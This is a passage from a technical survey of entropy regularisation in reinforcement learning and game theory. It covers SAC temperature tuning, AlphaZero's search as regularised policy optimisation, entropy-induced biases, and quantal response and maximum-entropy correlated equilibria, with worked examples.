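A temperature that suits one reward scale is wrong for another, and the rewards an agent earns change as it improves. The revised SAC asks the engineer for a minimum average entropy H̄ instead, and looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies it. The temperature becomes the multiplier on this constraint. The algorithm adjusts it by gradient descent on

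J(τ) = τ (H(π) − H̄).

If the policy is more random than required, τ falls. If it is less random, τ rises.

With payoffs of 1, 0 and 0 and a required entropy of 0.5, the temperature settles at about 0.40 and the best action has a probability of 0.86. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten raises the temperature to about 4.0 and leaves the policy unchanged. The entropy requirement applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere.

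SAC implementations now usually tune the temperature this way, according to the textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Researchers are still changing the constraint. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the required entropy during training, and *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) constrains the entropy of whole trajectories instead of single steps.

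### Tree search as a source of targets

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, arrived at a similar kind of target differently. Its policy network assigns a probability ρ(a) to each move. A tree search then simulates many continuations, returning to promising moves more often. The network learns to match the share of simulations that each move received, and the improved network guides the next search.

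The designers of AlphaZero chose the search rule by hand. With k moves, N simulations so far and n(a) of them spent on move a, the next simulation goes to the move with the highest

q(a) + c ρ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where q(a) is the search's estimate of the move's value and c is a constant. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the resulting visit shares approximate the policy π that maximises

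Σ π(a) q(a) − λ KL(ρ‖π), with λ = c√N/(k + N).

The reason follows from the solution, π(a) = λρ(a)/(m − q(a)), where the constant m makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives q(a) + λρ(a)/π(a) = m for every move. If visit shares (counting one extra visit per move) replace π(a), the sum on the left is exactly the quantity in AlphaZero's rule. Each simulation goes to the move with the largest sum, which raises that move's visit share and so lowers its sum. The sums therefore drift towards equality.

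This KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the usual penalty, so the solution isn't a softmax. If three moves have values of 1, 0 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a weight of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.32, 0.61 and 0.08. The usual penalty gave 0.23, 0.68 and 0.09. The weight also shrinks as the search continues, so longer searches rely less on the network's proposal. With three moves and c = 1, the weight is about 0.24 after 10 simulations and 0.10 after 100.

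Grill and colleagues then computed the regularised policy directly and used it in place of the visit shares. Their version outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control, and its advantage was clearest when the search was short. When a search finds a good move late, the computed policy changes at once, but the visit shares reflect this only after many more simulations.

### What the entropy is supposed to buy

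Haarnoja and colleagues claim that maximum-entropy training makes agents explore more widely, retains several good solutions and gives similar results across random seeds. In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) doubt that the usual arguments justify the objective. An agent can explore with a random policy without an entropy bonus, and if researchers test the deterministic version, they apparently did not want a random policy. Others argue that entropy makes the optimisation landscape smoother, but a smoother problem is useful only if its solution is also good for the original problem.

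The maximum-entropy policy is exactly right for some problems. In one example, a cookie is in one of two jars, with probability 0.8 of being in the left one, and a searcher picks a jar at random on each attempt, using the same probabilities every time. A searcher who always picks the left jar has a 0.2 probability of never finding the cookie. The expected number of attempts is lowest, at 1.8, when the searcher picks left two-thirds of the time. In general, the best probability of picking a jar is proportional to √p, where p is the probability that the jar holds the cookie. This is the softmax policy at τ = 1 for a reward of ½ log p. The result holds only if the searcher has no memory. A searcher who remembers that the left jar was empty looks in the right one next and needs 1.2 attempts on average.

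Their second example is a game against an adversary who changes the rewards, which extends the forecasting games behind Jaynes's principle. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the general theorem. For one decision among k actions at τ = 1, it amounts, up to a constant, to the following. The adversary sees the policy π and reduces the payoff of each action by d(a), which can be negative. The average of exp(d(a)) over the actions must not exceed 1. The most harmful choice is d(a) = log(kπ(a)), which lowers the payoffs of actions that the policy takes more often than 1/k and raises the rest. The expected payoff is then

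Σ π(a) u(a) + H(π) − log k.

Since log k is constant, the softmax policy has the highest worst-case payoff. With payoffs of 2 and 1, it takes the first action 73% of the time, and the adversary's best reply makes both actions worth 1.62. If a policy always takes the first action, the adversary can lower its payoff to 1.31.

This guarantee is exact, but the adversary it covers is unusual because the permitted changes depend on the policy. The theorem for changed dynamics is weaker because it gives only a lower bound and requires training on a more pessimistic reward, which is generally hard to compute without knowing the dynamics.

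The experimental results match the theory within limits. In a simulated peg-insertion task, an adversary moved the hole. Policies from ordinary and maximum-entropy training both almost always succeeded when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy policies succeeded at 1.5 to 2 cm, and neither kind succeeded beyond that. Eysenbach and Levine found that robustness required a fairly large weight on entropy, which also moves the policy further from the best one for the original reward.

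### The bias towards branches with many options

Suppose that one action leads to a single outcome worth 1.0, and another leads to a choice among three outcomes worth 0.9 each. The first action is better. At temperature τ, however, the soft value of the second is

τ log(3 exp(0.9/τ)) = 0.9 + τ ln 3.

At τ = 0.5 this is about 1.45, and the soft-optimal policy takes the worse branch about 71% of the time. It takes that branch more often than the better one whenever τ exceeds 0.1/ln 3, or about 0.09. If the agent is tested on its most likely action instead of a random draw, it does slightly worse, always earning 0.9 instead of averaging 0.93.

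As in the earlier choice between stopping and continuing, the extra value is the entropy of later choices. A softmax over the plain values of 1.0 and 0.9 would take the worse branch only 45% of the time. In 2017, Haarnoja and colleagues regarded the pursuit of future entropy as an advantage because it leads an agent to states where it can try many things. It is also useful if one of the three outcomes might later become unavailable, but it is an error if the payoffs are accurate and stable.

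Penalizing divergence from a uniform reference policy removes this particular bias. The penalty differs from an entropy bonus by τ log k, which matters here because the number of options k varies between states. With the penalty, the three-way choice has a value of exactly 0.9, and the policy takes the better branch 55% of the time.

In robot control, the range of actions is usually the same in every state, but the share of acceptable actions varies between states. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built an example in which actions are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, where a second action within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other earns −20. Any other first action leads to a bad state, where every action earns −1.

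At τ = 1, and ignoring a slight discount, the good state has a soft value of log(0.2e), or −0.61, because only a tenth of the range is acceptable there. The bad state has a soft value of log(2/e), or −0.31. The soft-optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state more often, even though it would almost always land in the narrow acceptable range in the good state. At temperatures below about 0.87, it goes to the good state more often. SAC learned a policy centred on the wrong half of the range, while PPO learned one centred on the correct half.

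Zhang and colleagues proved that one can add such traps at any state of any decision process. The trap consists of intermediate states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but give the maximum-entropy policy any chosen distribution at that state. Adding traps at every state can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy. The theorem doesn't show how often real tasks contain such traps.

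Their experiments suggest that some do. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all in simulation. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping on one leg. In the hopping task, entropy favoured a risky forward lean that looked worse at the time but led to higher rewards later.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect of entropy. Zhang and colleagues tested that effect more directly at the point where the vehicle was leaving its path. They trained a second critic without entropy on the data SAC had collected. It gave a higher value to steering back, while SAC's own critic gave a higher value to driving further off. Switching SAC to the second critic wherever the two differed strongly mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They present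 this as a diagnosis, not a practical algorithm, because comparing the critics across all actions is unrealistic in large problems.

### Separating the bonus from the step size

Stable training doesn't have to come from an entropy bonus. Policy mirror descent limits each update with a KL penalty towards the previous policy πₖ. If κ is the weight of this step penalty and τ the weight of the entropy bonus, the next policy is

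πₖ₊₁(a) proportional to πₖ(a)^(κ/(τ+κ)) × exp(Q(a)/(τ+κ)).

The table shows the probability of the better of two actions, with payoffs of 1 and 0, starting from an even split with κ = 1.

| Updates | Step penalty only (τ = 0) | Step penalty and entropy bonus (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 71% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% |

The step penalty affects how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up, because its reference policy moves along with the learner. The entropy bonus does change where it ends up. Magnetic mirror descent, a version for games which is discussed below, adds a term that pulls the policy towards a separate reference policy.

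In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017), Neu, Gómez and Jonsson used this distinction to compare two leading algorithms of the time. They showed that trust-region policy optimization, a predecessor of PPO, approximates mirror descent and converges to the optimal policy when its values are exact. A3C adds an entropy bonus to each update but ignores how a new policy changes the states the agent visits. It can end at different policies depending on its starting point and on noise.

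Adding an entropy bonus to mirror descent can speed up convergence. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) gives an error proportional to 1/K after K rounds with the step penalty alone, but with entropy added, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. However, the faster method converges to the biased solution unless the temperature falls during training. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) studies how to lower the temperature while balancing this bias against the remaining optimisation error. *On the Convergence of Policy in Unregularized Policy Mirror Descent* (2022) shows that the policy also converges without a bonus. In its small tests with matching step sizes, adding regularisation helped less than leaving it out.

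These proofs mostly assume accurate values, which neural networks don't provide. *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) therefore tested the entropy bonus and the step penalty in more than 500,000 training runs on four small tasks. When one term was weak, performance depended mainly on the other, which could partly replace it. Agents with neither term failed to solve the tasks. For the same entropy bonus, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen pair of weights would perform well ranged from under 1% to 14% depending on the form of the step penalty, and was about 7% for the common KL penalty. Constant weights often worked better than weights adjusted during training, which suggests that automatic tuning doesn't always help.

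The study also removed entropy from the value estimates and kept it only in the policy update. This made no noticeable difference on these tasks. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), which trains control policies from images, similarly found that using entropy only in the actor performed well across tasks and was easier to tune. Without entropy in the value estimates, the agent no longer gets extra value for having more options later, so in the example with three outcomes the worse branch's share falls from 71% to 45%.

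## What happens when every player is entropy-regularised?

In a game, when one player softens its policy, the others may have reason to change theirs, whereas the environment in a Markov decision process does not adapt to the agent. In a soft equilibrium, no player has reason to change its policy, because each policy is already the softmax response to the others.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the idea in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* as a statistical model of how people play. Their quantal response equilibrium (QRE) also allows smooth responses other than softmax, and the softmax version is called the logit QRE.

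### A fixed point of softmax responses

Write uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) for player i's expected payoff from action a when the other players follow the policies π₋ᵢ. A profile π is a logit QRE at temperature τ if, for every player i and action a,

πᵢ(a) = exp(uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(uᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ)/τ),

where the sum runs over player i's actions b. Policies appear on both sides, so this is a condition to satisfy and not a formula that gives the answer directly.

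By the identity for a single decision, the condition means that each player maximises its own expected payoff plus τ times its own entropy, with the others' policies held fixed. Garrido-Merchán describes a soft equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a different game whose payoffs include an entropy bonus. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) connects this to Jaynes's principle. If the payoff of each action is fixed at its equilibrium level, the soft equilibrium has the most entropy among all profiles with at least the same total payoff.

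Every finite game has a soft equilibrium at every positive temperature. Replacing each policy in a profile with the softmax response to the others defines a map from profiles to profiles, and a soft equilibrium is a profile that this map leaves unchanged. The map is continuous, and the set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such profile exists. The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary best responses, because they jump from one action to another.

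### Private shocks or costly control

One derivation uses the private Gumbel shocks of Rust's model. With two actions and shocks τε₁ and τε₂, a player takes the first action when ε₂ − ε₁ is less than (u(1) − u(2))/τ. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws is below x with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the player takes the first action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(u(1) − u(2))/τ)),

which is the softmax.

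In a game, each player knows its own shocks but not the others'. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that a QRE is then an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information. No player makes mistakes or randomises, but each looks random to the others. John Harsanyi used the same device in 1973 to explain mixed strategies, but he let the shocks shrink to zero, while a QRE keeps them.

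This derivation assumes the shocks have the same distribution for every action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 2, and only the worse one has a shock, which is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. The shock averages zero, yet the player takes the worse action 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues use examples like this to show that a model with unrestricted shocks can fit any behaviour.

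Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, instead start from the effort needed to avoid mistakes in carrying out a choice. Their decision maker has fixed payoffs, from which the disutility of this effort is subtracted. The softmax follows if the disutility is τ KL(π‖uniform), since this penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. The disutility is then zero for choosing uniformly at random and τ log k for always taking the same one of k actions. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, likewise model the disutility of reducing mistakes as a reduction in entropy, and relate it to a neural model in which the value the brain gives to each option is random and depends on the other options.

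The two derivations give the same probabilities but different average payoffs. Suppose there are k actions, each worth u. With private shocks, the player picks the action with the best shock, so its average payoff is τ log k higher than it would be with a single action. With costly control, it earns u for any k. Mattsson and Weibull present this normalisation as a difference from the usual approach.

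### Zero-sum games have exactly one soft equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let the row player have m actions and policy μ, the column player n actions and policy ν, and let the matrix A hold the row player's payoffs. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, write the regularised game with a single objective,

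f(μ, ν) = μᵀAν + τH(μ) − τH(ν),

which the row player maximises and the column player minimises. The term H(ν) doesn't depend on μ, so the row player is in effect maximising its own payoff plus its own entropy bonus. The same holds for the column player.

Entropy is strictly concave, so f is strictly concave in μ and strictly convex in ν. Each player therefore has only one best reply to the other. Suppose there were two soft equilibria, (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′), with μ′ different from μ. Then

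f(μ′, ν) < f(μ, ν) ≤ f(μ, ν′) ≤ f(μ′, ν′) ≤ f(μ′, ν).

The strict inequality holds because μ is the only best reply to ν. The others hold because ν is a best reply to μ, μ′ to ν′, and ν′ to μ′. Together, the inequalities imply that f(μ′, ν) is less than itself, which is impossible. The same argument rules out two different policies for the column player. At τ = 0 the strict inequality becomes weak and the contradiction disappears, which is why a zero-sum game can have many Nash equilibria.

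Exploitability, measured in the original game, is also easy to bound. Let μ* be the row player's best response to ν when entropy doesn't count. Since μ maximises payoff plus entropy,

μ*ᵀAν + τH(μ*) ≤ μᵀAν + τH(μ).

The row player therefore gains at most τ(H(μ) − H(μ*)) by switching to μ*, and this is at most τ log m. The column player gains at most τ log n in the same way. The exploitability of the soft equilibrium is at most

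τ(log m + log n).

Take a game in which the row player receives these payoffs from the column player:

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −1 |
| **Second** | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the row player takes its first action, and q the same for the column player. The first action beats the second by 5q − 2 for the row player and by 2 − 5p for the column player. Both differences are zero at p = q = 0.4, the only Nash equilibrium. A soft equilibrium satisfies

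p = 1/(1 + exp(−(5q − 2)/τ)) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 5p)/τ)).

Garrido-Merchán tracks the solution as the temperature falls. At the temperatures listed below, p > 0.4 and q < 0.4, so each player's best response is its second action and the exploitability is 2(p − q).

| τ | p | q | Exploitability | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.195 | 1.386 |
| 0.2 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.063 | 0.277 |
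| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 0.05 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.016 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

At τ = 1, the column player is already close to its Nash policy, but the row player is not. With q near 0.4, the row player's two actions earn almost the same, so its softmax policy stays near an even split. Most of the exploitability comes from this near-even split, since a column player who knew p could gain 0.173, while a row player who knew q could gain only 0.022.

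The bound is loose by a factor of four to seven here, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. If both players have 100 actions, a temperature of 0.001 guarantees an exploitability below 0.01. Cen and colleagues set the temperature to a quarter of the maximum the bound allows, because their algorithm stops at an approximate soft equilibrium and part of the allowed exploitability has to cover the approximation error.

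The same reasoning limits what each player can gain by deviating from a soft equilibrium of any finite game, but it doesn't limit how far the policies are from a Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation from an allowed range and both receive the lower claim, with a small reward for the lower claimant and an equal penalty for the higher one. Each traveller gains by undercutting the other by one unit, so both claim the minimum in the only Nash equilibrium. The gain is very small, however, and Goeree and colleagues report that for some payoffs the logit equilibrium puts almost all its probability at the upper end of the range.

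### Several soft equilibria in Chicken

Outside zero-sum games the players no longer share one objective, and the uniqueness proof fails. Return to Chicken, and let x and y be the probabilities that the two drivers stay on course. If the other driver stays with probability y, staying earns 1 − 2y more than swerving. A soft equilibrium satisfies

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2y)/τ)) and y = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2x)/τ)).

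The even mix, x = y = 1/2, solves both equations at every temperature. Above τ = 1/2 it is the only solution. Below τ = 1/2 there are also two asymmetric solutions, which are mirror images of each other. One has (x, y) near (0.76, 0.24) at τ = 0.45, (0.93, 0.07) at τ = 1/3 and (0.98, 0.02) at τ = 1/4. As the temperature falls further, this solution approaches the Nash equilibrium in which one driver always stays and the other always swerves.

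The threshold comes from a contraction argument. For two actions, the slope of the softmax probability with respect to the payoff difference is π(1 − π)/τ, which is at most 1/(4τ). In Chicken the payoff difference changes by 2 for each unit change in y, so a driver's response changes by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in the other's policy. Above τ = 1/2 this factor is less than one, so any two profiles move closer together when every driver switches to its softmax response. There is therefore only one soft equilibrium, and repeating the step converges to it from any starting point.

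The argument carries over to any finite game. Softmax probabilities respond to payoffs at a rate proportional to 1/τ, so when the temperature τ is high enough, the response map is a contraction and the soft equilibrium is unique. The required temperature depends on the size of the payoffs.

A contraction is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. In the zero-sum game above, the payoff differences change by 5 for each unit change in a policy, so the contraction argument proves uniqueness only for temperatures above 1.25. The soft equilibrium is nevertheless unique at every positive temperature. At τ = 1, players who repeatedly switch to their full softmax responses move away from it. A later section explains which smaller steps reach it.

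Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use this smoothness for training agents. An agent that estimates payoffs with a neural network or a similar approximation always makes some error, and a tiny error can switch the computed Nash equilibrium to a different one. They prove that the policies in their equilibrium, which combines soft responses with risk aversion, change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in estimated payoffs. A positive temperature alone is not enough for such a guarantee. In Chicken, there are three soft equilibria below τ = 1/2, and a rule for choosing among them may also jump from one to another.

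Even a game with one Nash equilibrium can have several soft ones. Harris, McCallum and Harre, in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, found this in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting is always better for each player, although both would do better if both cooperated. These payoffs give an example:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 5 |
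| **Defect** | 5, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

At τ = 0.1 the game has a symmetric soft equilibrium, in which both players cooperate about 8% of the time, and two mirror-image asymmetric ones, in which one player cooperates 26% of the time and the other 0.3%. Against someone who almost always defects, cooperating yields only 0.1 less than defecting, so a softmax player does it fairly often. Against someone who cooperates 26% of the time, it yields about 0.6 less, so the other player almost never does it. Only the symmetric equilibrium remains when the temperature is high enough or low enough.

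### Lowering the temperature to zero

If a sequence of soft equilibria converges as the temperature τ goes to zero, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proved this in 1995, and it also follows from the exploitability bound. A player with k actions can gain at most τ log k by deviating, which goes to zero with τ. Expected payoffs are continuous in the policies, so no player can gain by deviating at the limit.

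Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) studies the minority game, in which three players each choose one of two sides and do better on the less crowded one. If one player goes left and another goes right, the third is in the majority either way, so any probability of the third player choosing left gives a Nash equilibrium. Of the equilibria in which the third player mixes, only the even split is a limit of logit equilibria, because a softmax player who is almost indifferent chooses each side about half the time.

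The limit also does not always rule out bad choices. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two players each get 1 unless the row player chooses a and the column player chooses d, when both get 0. The row player's other action, b, is never worse than a and sometimes better, and the same is true of the column player's c compared with d. Both players should therefore avoid a and d if there is any small chance that the other will make an error, and Garrido-Merchán suggests that softmax exploration aims at equilibria that survive such errors. But at τ = 0.1 the game has a soft equilibrium in which the row player chooses a with probability 0.48, because the column player chooses d with probability below 0.01 and so a carries little risk. As the temperature falls, the column player's errors vanish so quickly that the row player's probability of choosing a approaches one half.

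At infinite temperature there is only one soft equilibrium, in which every player plays uniformly. The principal branch is the curve of soft equilibria that starts there. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in generic games, meaning almost all games, this curve leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the temperature approaches zero, so it can be used to choose among a game's Nash equilibria.

Chicken is one of the exceptions, because its symmetry keeps the drivers at the even mix while two other curves branch off at τ = 1/2. The exception disappears if the row driver earns slightly more, 4.2 instead of 4, by staying when the other swerves. The principal branch then passes through (0.53, 0.48) at τ = 1 and (0.96, 0.06) at τ = 1/3, and ends with the row driver staying and the other swerving. At about τ = 0.44, two more soft equilibria appear at a single point and then separate. One leads to the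 equilibrium in which the column driver stays, and the other leads to the mixed equilibrium.

Bland and Turocy explain that this pattern is general. At almost every temperature the number of soft equilibria is odd, and any curve other than the principal branch joins two Nash equilibria, so it must turn back at some positive temperature. The principal branch can turn back too, so Gambit, a software package for game theory, measures its steps by distance along the curve rather than by the change in λ = 1/τ. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) uses the principal branch when fitting logit equilibria to data. In its audited two-player games, it accepts the Nash limit as a candidate only if the computed curve passes checks that it converges there.

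*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* shows that in games with two players and two actions each, the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, provided the responses satisfy a monotonicity condition. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. In the altered Chicken game, the product is 1.2 × 1 when the row driver stays and 1 × 1 when the column driver stays, so the equilibrium in which the row driver stays is risk-dominant. A risk-dominant equilibrium is safer against the other player's errors, but it need not have the highest payoffs.

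Players who start elsewhere may follow a different curve. Suppose the drivers in the altered game start at τ = 1/3 in the soft equilibrium that favours the column driver, and the temperature slowly rises. This equilibrium disappears at about τ = 0.44, and if the drivers adjust gradually, they move to the one that favours the row driver. They stay there when the temperature comes back down.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study such jumps for a smooth form of Q-learning. They prove that, for any factor M, there are games and starting points where a period of high temperature leaves every player at least M times better off, and others where it leaves every player at least M times worse off. Raising the temperature and then lowering it can therefore affect which equilibrium the players reach, perhaps without the engineer intending it.

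### Soft equilibria when players move in turn

In a game with several moves, a player could apply the softmax once, to complete plans that specify an action for every situation, or separately at each decision. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) defines the equilibrium for games in which each player makes one choice, which can be the choice of a complete plan. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) introduced the agent QRE, which models the player as a separate agent at each decision point.

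The two versions treat threats differently. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which gives the entrant −2 and the incumbent −1. Once the firm has entered, a price war is against the incumbent's interest.

When the incumbent chooses a plan in advance, planning a price war lowers its expected payoff by twice the probability of entry. At τ = 0.05, there is a soft equilibrium in which the incumbent plans a price war half the time and the entrant comes in about once in 20,000 games. The even chance of a price war makes entry worth −0.5 to the entrant, so it almost always stays out, and the plan barely lowers the incumbent's expected payoff. In the agent QRE, the incumbent chooses after entry has happened, comparing a payoff of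 1 from not fighting with −1 from fighting. At the same temperature, it almost never fights, and the entrant almost always enters.

At any positive temperature, every action has a positive probability, so play can reach every decision point unless chance rules it out. Each player's beliefs about what has happened then follow from the policies. As the temperature falls, the logit agent QRE selects one sequential equilibrium in generic games, according to the 1998 paper. A sequential equilibrium requires sensible actions even at decision points that play never reaches. If players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the agent QRE is unique at each temperature, because each response depends only on later ones and can be worked out backwards from the end.

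But the agent QRE depends on how the modeller divides a choice into steps. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 0 and τ = 1, a single softmax takes the best action 58% of the time. Suppose the player instead chooses first between the best action and "something else", and then between the other two actions. The agent QRE assigns "something else" its expected payoff of 0, so the best action's share rises to 73%. Classical theory treats the two descriptions as the same game. The 1998 paper reports that people in experiments also respond to such differences, in the direction the model predicts.

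The soft Bellman recursion would give 58% in both cases, because it adds log 2, the entropy of the later choice, to the value of "something else". The agent QRE leaves later entropy out of the values, as do the methods described above that use entropy only in the policy update. Cen and colleagues include it when they extend their zero-sum result to Markov games, where both players act at once in each state. They repeatedly solve a regularised matrix game in each state and use its value, including the entropy terms, in the payoffs of earlier states.

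*Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) gives each of two players its own temperature. When the players move in sequence, the solution is logit choice at each decision node, and when they move simultaneously, it is the ordinary logit QRE. A caveat in the paper is that temperature describes only the imperfect rationality that arises because processing information takes resources.

Working with complete plans also becomes impractical, because a player with k actions at each of n decision points has kⁿ plans. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, says that computing logit QRE in sequential games is generally intractable. Hou proposes a variant based on the sequence form, which records probabilities for a player's sequences of moves instead of complete plans.

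### Payoff units and duplicated actions

Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs leaves its softmax response unchanged. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that an older rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to its payoff, lacks this property. With payoffs of 1 and 2, a player following the older rule chooses the worse action 33% of the time. Adding 10 to both payoffs raises this to 48%.

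Doubling everyone's payoffs is equivalent to halving the temperature, as it is with a single decision, so it moves the players along the same path. Bland and Turocy describe λ as having units of inverse utility. Doubling only one player's payoffs can change the path itself. In Chicken, the lopsided equilibria appear at a temperature of 0.5, and doubling the row driver's payoffs raises this to about 0.71. At τ = 0.6, the original game therefore has one soft equilibrium and the rescaled game has three, although both games have the same Nash equilibria.

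Duplicated actions have a similar effect. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, notes that logit choice satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the ratio between two actions' probabilities doesn't depend on which other actions are available. Adding a copy of an action therefore takes probability from every other action, not only from the original.

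In a game, the opponent then responds to the shift. Suppose the player who wins matching pennies when the coins match has two names for tails. At τ = 1, this player shows heads only 41% of the time, and the other shows heads 59%. The extra name lowers the first player's average score by about 0.03 points a game. At the Nash equilibrium, both players still show heads half the time.

Duplicating an action can also change which equilibrium the principal branch selects. Suppose the row driver in symmetric Chicken can swerve left or right, with the same result. At high temperatures this driver swerves about two-thirds of the time, which makes staying more attractive to the column driver. The branch ends with the row driver swerving and the column driver staying. Lowering the temperature shrinks the bias in the probabilities towards zero but doesn't reverse the selection.

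Whether this is a defect depends on the use. Sensitivity to scale is desirable in a model of behaviour, since people should make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, and money gives the payoffs a natural unit. Sensitivity to duplicated actions is harder to defend, because giving one act two names doesn't give a person two independent moods or two ways to choose it by mistake. If the actions are different, such as going to two equally good restaurants, counting both is reasonable.

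A more basic problem with the logit QRE as a general solution for games is that a common temperature has no defined meaning in standard utility theory, which doesn't fix the scale of a player's payoffs or make different players' units comparable. An engineer has more control because the rewards already have a scale, each player can have its own temperature, and a reference policy can cancel the effect of duplicated actions, as it does for a single decision.

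## How can entropy pick one equilibrium out of many?

Soft equilibria are usually only approximate equilibria of the original game. Entropy can instead be used to choose among the exact equilibria, by taking the one with the highest entropy. There is always exactly one such correlated equilibrium, but several Nash equilibria can tie, because a mixture of two Nash equilibria is generally not a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. A referee can mix them evenly by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, but the drivers cannot produce that mixture by choosing independently.

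### The maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

Ortiz and colleagues define the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium as the correlated equilibrium whose joint distribution has the largest entropy. Let P(a) be the probability of the joint action a, which contains one action aᵢ for each player i. Let Gᵢ(a, b) be player i's gain from switching from aᵢ to b while the others keep to a. The equilibrium conditions say that for every player i, every recommended action x and every alternative b,

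Σ P(a) Gᵢ(a, b) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the joint actions in which player i takes x.

The derivation follows the one for whole paths. Attach a multiplier λᵢ(x, b) ≥ 0 to each condition and set the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to P(a) to zero. The result is

P(a) = exp(−Σ λᵢ(aᵢ, b) Gᵢ(a, b)) / Z(λ),

with the sum over all players i and alternatives b. Z(λ) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A joint action is less likely if players would gain by leaving it and more likely if they would lose. The multipliers determine how strongly each possible gain or loss counts. If a player strictly prefers x to b when told to play x, then λᵢ(x, b) is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the player is exactly indifferent between the two.

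With n players and at most m actions each, there are at most nm(m − 1) multipliers. For ten players with five actions each, 200 multipliers replace a table of about 9.8 million probabilities. Z(λ) is still a sum over all joint actions, so computing it can be slow. It is faster if each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours, because the distribution then splits into one factor per neighbourhood and standard methods for graphical models apply.

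The exponential formula gives every joint action a positive probability. But no correlated equilibrium uses an action that is always worse than some other action, so in games with such an action the formula holds only as a limit. Ortiz and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each player gain up to a tiny amount ε by disobeying their recommendation.

*A Coupled Optimization Framework for Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead adds an entropy bonus to the players' objectives in an extended game. The extended game's solution is only an approximate correlated equilibrium of the original game, with an error that depends on the weight of the entropy bonus.

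### Chicken

In Chicken, the equilibrium conditions require only that neither a crash nor both drivers swerving be more likely than either outcome in which one driver stays and the other swerves. Ziebart and colleagues compare four correlated equilibria of the game, and the table adds the one with the lowest total payoff.

| Correlated equilibrium | Crash | Only row stays | Only column stays | Both swerve | Payoffs |
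|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for row | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4, 1 |
| Best for column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| Highest total payoff | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8/3, 8/3 |
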